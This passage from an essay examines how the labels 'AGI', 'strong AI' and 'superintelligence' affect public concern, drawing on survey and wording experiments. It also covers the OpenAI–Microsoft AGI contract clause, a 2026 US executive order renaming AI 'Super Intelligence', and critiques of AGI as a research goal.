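Pauketat and her colleagues also asked when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would arrive. They left all three terms undefined to learn how people responded to the words themselves. The Sentience Institute, which runs the AIMS surveys, reports median answers of 2 years for AGI and 5 years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

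By the usual research definitions, AGI can't arrive three years before human-level AI, so many respondents must have had something less capable in mind. The Sentience Institute suggests that people expect AI to become general first and reach human level soon afterwards, which resembles Goertzel's distinction between how general a system is and how intelligent it is. The survey ran from May to July 2023, when ChatGPT was about six months old and could already discuss almost any subject. Someone who took "general" to mean broad could reasonably have thought that AGI was close.

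BroBible, an entertainment site, reports that 30% of respondents to the AIMS survey believed AGI already existed. The survey did not include BroBible's description of AGI as able to perform any task a human can, so the figure does not show that 30% of Americans thought such a machine existed.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, whose questions define what counts as success, also gave different dates for different standards. In December 2023 they expected AGI in August 2032, about nine years after the survey, but "weakly general" AI about three years after it. The public's estimate of two years is much closer to the forecast for the weaker standard.

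The AIMS medians leave out everyone who thought the machine in question would never exist, so they make the public as a whole seem more convinced than it is that the machine is coming soon. The group left out may also differ from term to term, for example if more people said "never" about superintelligence than about AGI. Round numbers are another problem, since people who are guessing tend to choose 2, 5 or 10 years. Even so, it would be strange for AGI to have an earlier median than human-level AI if most people took the two terms to mean the same thing.

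This weakens the idea that "AGI" is alarming in itself. A person who takes it to mean a more versatile chatbot has little reason to find it more frightening than "AI". She might still worry because she expects it so soon, but her forecast would be causing the worry, not the term. "Superintelligence" is different. Its median was the same as the median for human-level AI. Respondents may have seen the two as much the same thing, or they may have agreed with Good that the step between them is short.

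Many people expressed worry even when the question just said "AI". In the same survey, 48% of people with an opinion agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". A ban on "artificial general intelligence" smarter than humans had 63% support, and a ban on data centres large enough to train "AI systems" smarter than humans had 64%. The longer term had no obvious extra effect, but the two policies also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

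The phrasing of a question can affect answers more than the name of the technology does. The Sentience Institute found that 71% of people supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% said they opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. If phrasing made no difference, the second figure should have been about 29%. Some people probably agree with whatever statement they are shown. Researchers' forecasts also changed by decades with the wording of AI Impacts' questions, so phrasing affects experts too.

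### Experiments that change one word

In 2019, GovAI, an AI governance research group at Oxford, published two wording experiments with 2,000 US adults. In one, the researchers randomly gave each person the term "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" and asked which of ten applications used it. The list included Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots. The term changed how often people chose every application except social robots that interact with humans. People who saw "automation" chose about one more application than those who saw "AI", after the researchers adjusted for how long each person spent on the survey.

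This shows that the public doesn't treat technical terms as interchangeable. But the answers should differ, because the four terms refer to different things. Participants in this experiment also didn't have to say whether the technology worried them.

The other experiment came closer to measuring concern. The researchers asked whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" required careful management. Average agreement differed by less than a tenth of a point between the wordings. If the words made no difference, gaps at least that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time (p = 0.146). However, 82% of Americans agreed with the statement, and more than half totally agreed. Agreement that high left little room for a word to increase it, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on worry.

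The most detailed evidence comes from *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022). In the first of its two experiments, the researchers randomly gave each of 397 people one of ten terms for a system that makes decisions or helps people make them, with no other information. The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 14% in how controllable it seemed. These are close to the two qualities in Slovic's research, because a lack of control is part of dread. So a name can change the impressions that, according to Slovic, underlie worry.

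The name had no detectable effect on what people thought the system could do. Participants compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, including predicting the weather, evaluating job interviews and diagnosing mental illness. Their answers depended heavily on the task, but answers for "artificial intelligence" did not differ significantly from those for any of the other nine terms. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human may have made people think of every system simply as "not a human".

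In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which either a human manager or one of six named systems made a decision about a worker called Chris. In one version, the decision-maker told him which machine part to check, and in the other it judged his performance by analysing his calls with customers. Within each version, only the decision-maker changed. People then rated how fair the decision was and how much they trusted it, on scales from 1 to 7.

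| Term, compared with "artificial intelligence" | Familiarity | Controllability | Fairness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | Higher | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Algorithm | Higher | No clear difference | Higher | Higher |
| Automated system | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Robot | Lower | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
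| Sophisticated statistical model | Lower | No clear difference | Higher | Higher |

The first two columns come from the first experiment and the others from the second. None of the terms did worse than "artificial intelligence" on fairness or trust, which gives some support to the idea that a grander name causes unease. Unfamiliarity can't be the reason, because "sophisticated statistical model" was less familiar than "artificial intelligence" and people still trusted it more. "Computer program" was more familiar and more controllable, but gained no clear advantage in trust. "Robot" did better than "artificial intelligence", even though many robots in fiction are villains.

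The advantage also depended on the task. People rated the "statistical model" as the fairest and most trustworthy of the six when the system judged Chris's performance, but lowest when it assigned him work. Average trust ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 across the terms for judging performance, and from 4.60 to 5.28 for assigning work. Even the least trusted term for a system that assigned work scored higher than the most trusted term for one that judged performance, so the task affected trust more than the term did.

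These experiments had few participants per condition, with about 40 for each term in the first and about 44 for each combination of term and task in the second. More than three quarters of the participants were in the UK, and the samples were not representative. Langer and colleagues measured trust and fairness rather than fear, and they did not test "AGI" or "superintelligence". The results make it plausible that wording affects worry, but they don't establish that it does for those two terms.

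### Experiments that change the whole message

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe. They did not reduce concern about present harms, which some critics had feared talk of existential risk would do.

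Present harms still worried participants much more. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* gives job losses and systematic bias in AI decisions as examples, and describes the participants as people in the US and the UK. The results give some support to a weaker claim than the hypothesis, that frightening stories make people more afraid. The researchers changed the danger in the story, so the results can't show what effect changing only the machine's name would have had.

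In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages with 1,063 US adults, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each.

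Of the six topics, jobs scored highest, children also scored very well, and existential risk scored lowest overall. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the abstract it came last in every group.

People may still worry about extinction. The method makes participants choose between messages, so a theme can come last even if everyone finds it worrying. It also doesn't measure whether anyone's attitude changed. Three messages are a small sample of a theme, so one message can lower its average a good deal. This happened with mental health, where one message was about a person whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been about zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best and worst about equally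 often.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, including the Seismic Foundation. They offer three psychological explanations for the weak result, though they did not test them in the experiment: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it difficult to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Nuclear war is a difficult case for these explanations, because the 1983 film *The Day After* raised concern about an extreme danger. They reply that Hiroshima and the Second World War had already made such destruction part of human experience.

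Slovic's research and the message test are compatible, because people can dread something without being motivated to act on it. Someone may think superintelligence would be terrible and still have no idea what to do about it, whereas a threat to her children's safety gives her something to demand from a politician. The same was partly true of jobs, the strongest theme. People in focus groups cared deeply about their work, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely saw the danger as a political matter.

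### The Future of Life Institute poll

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 US adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October, about two kinds of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published it, is a campaigning organisation that in 2023 called for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI, so the poll's wording deserves a careful look.

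The pollsters asked about "Expert-level AI" and "Superhuman AI" instead of "AGI" and "superintelligence". They described Expert-level AI as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as diagnosing illness, drafting contracts and learning new skills. They described Superhuman AI as significantly exceeding the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. These descriptions are close to common definitions of AGI and superintelligence, so the poll shows what people think when they don't have to guess what the terms mean.

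| Position on development | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Not bought in": never, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 56% | 64% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| "Bought in": through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The broad "not bought in" category includes both people who want a permanent ban (30% of all respondents for Superhuman AI) and people who would welcome the technology once it was shown to be safe. The executive summary puts the share of people "bought in" to Expert-level AI at just under one in ten, which doesn't match the 17% given later.

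Opposition was 8 points higher for Superhuman AI, but besides having a different name, that machine was much more powerful and its description was more dramatic. In the descriptions, critics warned of "significant risks" from Expert-level AI and "extreme risks" from Superhuman AI, and the benefits grew from "many" to "enormous". Respondents also read that many AI researchers think the step from one to the other could take months or even weeks. The same people answered about both machines, so some may have kept their answers consistent, while others may have adjusted the second answer to show that they had noticed the difference.

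GovAI had found a similar pattern earlier. On a five-point scale, average support for developing high-level machine intelligence was 0.24 points lower than for developing AI. Here too, the same respondents rated a more powerful technology and a broader one, not two names for the same thing.

The 2025 poll also casts doubt on the idea that people fear advanced AI mainly because they don't know about it. Among respondents who scored high on a short test of what AI can already do, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low. But people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually open to the technology, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. The poll doesn't show why these groups differed.

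### The missing experiment

The most direct test of this half of the hypothesis would be fairly easy to run, but nobody seems to have published it. Randomly assigned groups would read the same description of a machine, called "strong AI" for one group, "AGI" for another and "superintelligence" for a third.

It would need more people than most of the existing experiments had in each group. Suppose that about half the public is worried about the machine when the researchers call it "AI", and that we want to detect a change of 5 percentage points when they use another name. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

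n = 2p(1 − p)(a + b)² / d²

where:

- p is the share of people who are worried, here 0.5.
- d is the difference to detect, here 0.05.
- a is 1.96, the value for a test at the 5% level. Such a test will wrongly report a difference about one time in 20 when there is none.
- b is 0.84, the value for 80% power. If the true difference is 5 points, the experiment will detect it four times out of five.

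Each group would need 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.80² / 0.05², or about 1,570 people. Testing three names against a control group with plain "AI" would therefore take about 6,280 people. Comparing each name separately with "AI" also creates three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% significance level by three corrects for this, but raises the requirement to about 2,100 people per group, or 8,400 in total. The Zurich experiments had 10,800 people, so a study of this size is feasible.

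An experiment could reasonably aim to detect a difference of 5 points. In the Future of Life Institute poll, a much more powerful machine and a more alarming description raised opposition by only 8 points, so a change of name alone would probably have a smaller effect. Detecting even smaller differences soon requires very large samples, because halving the difference quadruples the sample needed. Groups of 44, the average size in Langer and colleagues' second experiment, could reliably detect only a difference of about 30 points on a yes-or-no question. GovAI's three groups of roughly 670 could detect a difference of about 8. A null result from an experiment of either size would not rule out a real effect of 5 points.

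Langer and colleagues suspect that names matter most when people know nothing else about a system, and that details about how it works would weaken the effect. An experiment that gives everyone the same full description might therefore find almost no difference between names, even if the word has an effect in a headline with no description. The researchers could instead give half of each group only the name and ask them what they think the machine can do. If the names affect worry only when there is no description, people are probably using them to guess what the machine is. If a difference remains when everyone has read the same description, the word itself is adding to the worry.

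The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment from time to time. The AIMS answers about "AGI" date from 2023, and the US government has since begun to use "superintelligence" for AI in general. People who hear the word used for ordinary chatbots may come to find it less frightening, or they may become more worried about chatbots.

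## What companies and governments do with the words

From 2019 to 2026, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made billions of dollars depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI. In September 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". A vague term has more effect in a contract or an order than in a survey, because someone has to decide who gets paid or what an official may write.

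### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing power and would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under the contract, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology once OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved AGI. According to The Decoder, this was meant to keep a technology that might change the world from ending up solely with one profit-driven company.

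The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter, as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The contract let OpenAI, which stood to gain from declaring AGI, judge whether a system met this definition. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, reports that some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". Microsoft agreed to it anyway because it was so far behind in AI in 2019.

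When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the two companies added a second trigger called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that OpenAI's AI could generate the maximum profits the company's investors were entitled to. Microsoft's maximum was $92 billion at the time. The Information, which first reported the trigger, put the total for all the earliest investors at about $100 billion.

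The Information's wording of the definition, quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, requires systems to have "the ability to generate" $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's board could therefore have relied on a forecast and acted years before the money came in, although Microsoft had to approve the method. Many people took the definition to mean that AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had earned the $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* described it roughly that way and noted that OpenAI, then losing money, did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

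Accountants can check whether a system passes a profit test, but the test doesn't measure general intelligence. A system that only placed advertisements could pass if it made enough money, and even a system that could do any job might fail if rivals sold equally good ones and drove the price down to the cost of running them. The profit figure came from the limit on investors' returns and had nothing to do with what machines can do, so the test makes more sense as a rule about when OpenAI could satisfy its investors than as a definition of AGI.

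By June 2025, the clause was delaying OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit arm. Microsoft, which could block the plan, wanted the clause removed. The Decoder reports that Altman suggested AGI was within sight, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called such talk "AGI hype" and said the real test would be 10% annual growth in the world economy. Each man's opinion suited his company, since a declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI from Microsoft and ended Microsoft's access. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. On DeepMind's scale, such an agent would count as narrow AI no matter how well it programmed.

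As one possible compromise, the negotiators considered replacing "AGI" in the contract with "artificial superintelligence", to push Microsoft's loss of its rights further into the future. This would have been a deliberate version of the effect described by the hypothesis about reassurance, in which researchers can make a danger seem remote by attaching it to a grander term.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced new terms with Microsoft that still referred to AGI but required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of it (OpenAI, 2025). Until then, OpenAI alone had been able to decide, and Microsoft had reportedly worried about a premature declaration (Fortune, 2025). The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify the test they would apply. A declaration would also matter less under the new terms, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through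 2032, including any that OpenAI built after reaching AGI.

| Terms | Who would decide | What a finding of AGI would end |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology |
| "Sufficient AGI", added in 2023 | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft had to approve | Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | Microsoft's exclusivity, the revenue-share agreement, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods if 2030 had not already ended them |
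| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

The panel never had to rule. In February 2026, the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they dropped both. The new terms that Microsoft (2026) announced don't mention AGI. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap that GeekWire, citing The Information, gives as $38 billion. The payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison read as the end of the AGI clause. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) concluded that AGI now matters almost only as a narrative.

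The immediate cause was commercial. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft feared this would breach their contract. In the two renegotiations after 2023, the companies first reduced what depended on the word "AGI" and then removed it, as one would expect if neither trusted it as a trigger for large payments. They did not say, however, that the term was too vague to use.

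The change also affects how to read the claims of September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft could have lost access to the technology if OpenAI's board had decided that Greg Brockman was right. By the time he spoke, no payment between the two companies depended on whether AGI had arrived. He could therefore make the claim with fewer consequences, but he also had one less reason to make it insincerely.

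### AGI as a promise to investors

Critics of the industry argue that AGI matters less as a research goal than as a way to attract money. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, calls this "AGI mythology". In its view, a technology that will supposedly solve almost everything becomes a reason to put off questions about what it costs and who benefits. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how the promise of AGI can keep attracting attention and investment because it has no set date, so nobody can show now that it is false.

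The usual reply is that the founders believed in AGI before anyone paid them to build it. Shane Legg suggested the name around 2002, years before he co-founded DeepMind. Fortune (2019) reports that Musk helped found OpenAI because the prospect of machines teaching themselves until they eclipsed humans disturbed him so much. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (TechYes, 2026) collects trial exhibits, including a June 2015 email between Altman and Musk about the laboratory's mission. OpenAI also published its Charter more than a year before Microsoft invested. The email is better evidence of belief than the Charter because it was private, although it was part of a conversation with a future funder.

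This answers the accusation of insincerity but not the rest of the argument, because people can raise money with a belief they sincerely hold. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI described beneficial AGI as the most important technological development in human history and explained why it needed capital. Investment may also affect which beliefs the public hears. Founders who doubted that AGI was possible would have had a harder time raising billions, so the public would hear less from them even if every founder who got funding were honest.

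Microsoft, the investor we know most about, fits the hype argument badly. It put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, yet by 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was dismissing talk of AGI as hype. For most of that time, Microsoft would have lost rights it had paid for if OpenAI had reached AGI, so it was mainly buying what OpenAI built before then. GeekWire reports that Nadella testified that the return on the investment could just as easily have been zero. Other investors may have been paying for the larger promise, but this deal suggests that a company can invest billions in an AGI laboratory to get its ordinary products.

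### From "AGI" to "superintelligence"

In August 2025, between the dispute over the clause and the agreement on a panel, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", because companies and individuals define it differently. The complaint is reasonable, given the five families of definition. It was also convenient for Altman, whose company was then negotiating over what the term meant.

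In 2023, OpenAI described superintelligence as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and in June 2025 Altman called the company "a superintelligence research company". The 2023 description is close to how researchers use the word, but it depends on the meaning of AGI, a term Altman would soon call not very useful.

Two leaders at Meta have used "superintelligence" to mean different things. In July 2025 the company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would know its user well and help with that person's own goals. His description is mostly about whom the assistant serves and gives little idea of how capable it must be. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since warned that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026,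 *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November 2025, shortly after the new contract allowed it to pursue AGI on its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, used the term "humanist superintelligence" for very advanced AI that stays within limits and serves people. His examples included systems for particular fields such as medicine. By the research definition, a system that surpasses every doctor but can't do anything else is narrow AI, not superintelligence.

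These changes fit the argument about deep hype quite well, because a company that depends on promises needs a more distant goal once AGI seems near enough for someone to check. But a company that thinks it is close to one goal will also naturally name the next, so the change of word alone is weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if the companies avoided saying how to recognise the new goal. None of these three statements included a test, but a test would be unusual in an announcement of ambition.

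### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It requires executive agencies, as far as the law permits, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. Agencies need not alter existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order's text.

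The order gives "Super Intelligence" the same definition that an existing statute gives "artificial intelligence": a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. The most capable models meet this definition, but so does a program that recommends films. In federal documents that program now counts as Super Intelligence, though researchers would still call it narrow AI.

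This doesn't fit the reason the order gives in its opening section, which is that "today's frontier systems" do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. That may be true of frontier systems, but most systems the statute covers are far less advanced. On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments about controls and audits for frontier models. So the White House used the term that day both for the most advanced systems and for all AI.

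The definition may change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition that "reflects the capabilities" described in its opening section, along with any changes to existing laws. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, so Kratsios could have met the deadline without anything being published. Only Congress can change the statute. If it took the opening section literally and limited "Super Intelligence" to frontier systems, the term would move partway back towards its research meaning, but agencies would need a name for all other AI.

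Trump explains the new name by saying that "artificial" is the wrong word. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that it makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* quotes him comparing artificial intelligence to fake news. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted by MeriTalk, argues more carefully that the new name conveys "the true capabilities" of the technology.

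News organisations reported another motive. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve increasingly negative perceptions of AI after a national backlash over electricity prices and jobs. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, also says the aim was to repair AI's image. The order doesn't mention public opinion, but its praise for "limitless opportunities" is easier to explain as promotion than as an effort at accuracy.

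If that was the aim, the White House was counting on words like "superintelligence" not to worry outsiders, contrary to the second half of the hypothesis. Trump seems to have noticed the risk. Giella reports that in December he praised the word but then said it "might be too super" at times and called for a little care.

### Compliance and resistance

Federal agencies have mostly complied, but not thoroughly. Mondaq reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, posted a notice that it was updating its communications "as directed". Giella found that other agencies were less consistent. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an agreement about the AI supply chain, described it as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence but used "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "the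 frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 Office of Science projects listed had "AI" in their names, including "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization".

The order states no penalty for such lapses, has no enforcement provision and imposes nothing on private parties, but Trump has talked as though it applied to everyone. Arnold & Porter reports that on 8 October he called people who say "Artificial Intelligence" "THE ENEMY". In late November, after a Fox News presenter had used the old term, he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new one mandatory. The commission regulates publicly traded companies, and its staff could ask them why their filings say "AI". According to the Straits Times, a binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it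 as compelled speech under the First Amendment. The new term is spreading to some extent without a rule. At one White House event, Musk said "AI" and then corrected himself to "SI".

California did the opposite. On 30 September, the day after Trump signed his order, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one requiring state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government" (quoted in Giella). For now, only the vocabulary differs. If Congress adopted a new definition and the states kept the old one, a company's system could count as AI under a state law but fall outside the federal law on SI. Mondaq warns of such inconsistent rules and notes that federal terms may also diverge from international technical standards.

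### What polls could show about the new name

The order changed the technology's name but kept its legal definition, so it looks like a rare natural experiment that could have tested the effect of the wording. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and comparing polls from before and after the order would probably reveal little about the word.

Before the order, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI, while 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. A later poll that repeated these questions about "AI" would not test the new name. If it asked about "Super Intelligence" instead, any change in the answers could also reflect other events since the first poll. In that period the companies signed the accord, OpenAI cancelled a model launch over safety concerns, and the country held midterm elections. The data-centre question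 is especially unsuitable because renaming AI doesn't change how much electricity a data centre uses.

The midterms are even weaker evidence. According to The Straits Times, voters made their unfavourable view of the technology clear in those elections, five weeks after the order. This suggests the new name had not repaired the technology's image by then. It doesn't show whether the name helped a little, did harm or had no effect, because people vote on many issues and most voters had probably heard the new term only a few times.

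Pollsters can avoid the problem of timing by asking both versions on the same day, using "AI" for a random half of the sample and "Super Intelligence" for the other. But "Super Intelligence" is now associated with President Trump. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* quotes Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, who said he would "immediately disregard" anything said by someone who used the phrase. Someone like him might react badly to the phrase in a poll because it reminds him of Trump, whether or not he fears a very intelligent machine.

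Researchers could reduce this problem by reporting results separately for Trump's supporters and opponents. If the name increased worry in both groups, the name itself would be a more likely cause than its association with Trump. Researchers could also run the experiment in another English-speaking country, where fewer people would connect the name with a federal order. The US government could run a very large version on America.gov, its new AI-powered portal, by randomly varying what the site calls its assistant and seeing who uses it. However, the order seems to forbid calling the assistant "AI", which half of the experiment would require.

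### Warnings about superintelligence

Many of the most serious warnings about AI concern superintelligence as researchers use the word. Six days before Trump signed his order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning it, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. People who know the word only from federal websites could think the proposal would ban the chatbot that answers their Medicare questions.

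The bill's legal meaning does not depend on the order, because the bill has its own definition of artificial superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that this definition covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The first part is close to the research sense. The second refers only to what the system could do to people, so a system with limited abilities might qualify if those abilities were dangerous enough. A separate pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that renaming the technology would not affect. The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and the order would make it hard for officials to acknowledge that name.

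The risk is greater in speeches and headlines, which rarely include definitions. When Sanders declared a "national emergency" in December and again called for a ban on superintelligence, his supporters presumably understood which machines he meant. Someone used to the official meaning might think he wanted to abolish all AI and dismiss him as an extremist. Conversely, someone who has just used a government service advertised as Super Intelligence, and then hears that superintelligence may escape human control, may become afraid of the service. An experiment could test which reaction is more common, and the answer probably depends on how familiar people already are with the research meaning.

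Giella notes that the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while Trump writes it as two capitalized words. Careful readers can use this difference to tell the meanings apart, but it can't be heard in speech. Wang's warning would be harder to misunderstand, because he stated how far beyond people the machine would be. Even if "AI" replaced his term, the danger he described would still be clear.

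Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, has proposed keeping "super intelligence" for its older meaning. He predicted in December that, from the following year, Congress would not call AI "SI" except when referring to a frontier language model close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence". This use would still be slightly broader than the research meaning, because it includes models that are only close to that bar. Federal officials have less freedom, because the usual word for a machine that outperforms the best people in virtually every field now officially covers programs that recommend films as well. They may still be able to use "artificial general intelligence", which the order doesn't mention, although Trump wants to retire the word "artificial".

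## Whether to keep, drop or replace the term

People use "strong AI" and "AGI" to set research goals, forecast when machines will reach some level of ability, write rules and warn about dangers. A vague term can be good enough for a research goal, because researchers can work towards something they can't yet define, but it is useless in a rule that officials have to enforce.

"Strong AI" works badly as a research goal and in forecasts, laws and warnings. In Searle's sense it makes a poor research goal because no behaviour could show that a laboratory had achieved it. A forecast of "strong AI by 2035" could be about machines with minds or about machines that do most jobs, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If a law restricted strong AI, a company could have a philosopher testify, perhaps sincerely, that its product understands nothing. A warning about strong AI may lead people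 to think that only conscious machines are dangerous, although Gubrud's war machine did not need to be conscious. The term is still the right name for Searle's hypothesis, and historians need it to explain what Kurzweil and Nilsson wrote, but there is little other reason to use it.

"AGI" has a better record, at least as a research goal.

### A name for a field

Goertzel's best argument for the name is what happened after he began using it. Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him about this in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. Goertzel wanted money and collaborators for his own work on general intelligence, and he wanted to encourage other people's work on it too. In 2006 he and the futurist Bruce Klein held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. He hadn't fully realised until then how many AI researchers had similar ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. Nilsson had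 described researchers in this position, and annual conferences gave them somewhere to meet from 2008. Goertzel admits that nobody can know how the field would have developed without his efforts.

The term's vagueness probably helped, because a strict definition could have kept some researchers away. According to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction to the field on a Temple University website, around 40 researchers came to the workshop without agreeing on what AGI was or how to build it. They did agree that researchers should study intelligence as a whole. Many of them saw "AGI" as the original "AI", with a "G" added because people working on specific problems had taken over the old name. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he deliberately kept the conferences open to every approach because earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one method.

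Shane Legg, who suggested the term, also meant it for a field of study. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he recalls that people online soon started asking when we would have AGI. They were using the term for a kind of machine, and that use needs a definition. Legg thinks he perhaps should have supplied one, but he doesn't regret the term, because people needed a way to refer to breadth. He says "advanced AI" wouldn't convey that, because AlphaFold is advanced but very narrow.

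Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to making AGI the "north star", or single goal, of all AI research. They don't object to a few dozen enthusiasts having a name for their interest. They describe six "traps", problems that AI research already has and that, in their view, talk of AGI makes worse.

The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word and assume that they share a goal. Legg's experience is an example, although he is on the other side of the argument. When he asks people why their dates for AGI differ from his, he often finds that they define it differently, and sometimes that they agree with him about what will happen. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about what is worth having as purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite proposals for "universal intelligence", such as Legg and Hutter's formula, as an example. *Unsocial Intelligence*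 (2024) criticizes other definitions of AGI and human-level AI on the same grounds. "Generality debt" means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A system advertised as able to act in any environment has no normal operating conditions under which an engineer could test it.

"Supercharging bad science" is the trap of making claims too vague to refute. One group of researchers said their model showed "imagination" because it could link objects to a wider visual context, which may have little to do with what people mean by the word. In a "goal lottery", researchers pursue a goal because of luck or incentives, regardless of its merits. For example, deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because suitable hardware happened to be available. Researchers had neglected it for decades, while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written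 rules. "Normalised exclusion" means leaving people out of decisions about research that affects them or that they know most about. For example, the media often repeat claims that AI will replace the experts in some profession without asking any of them.

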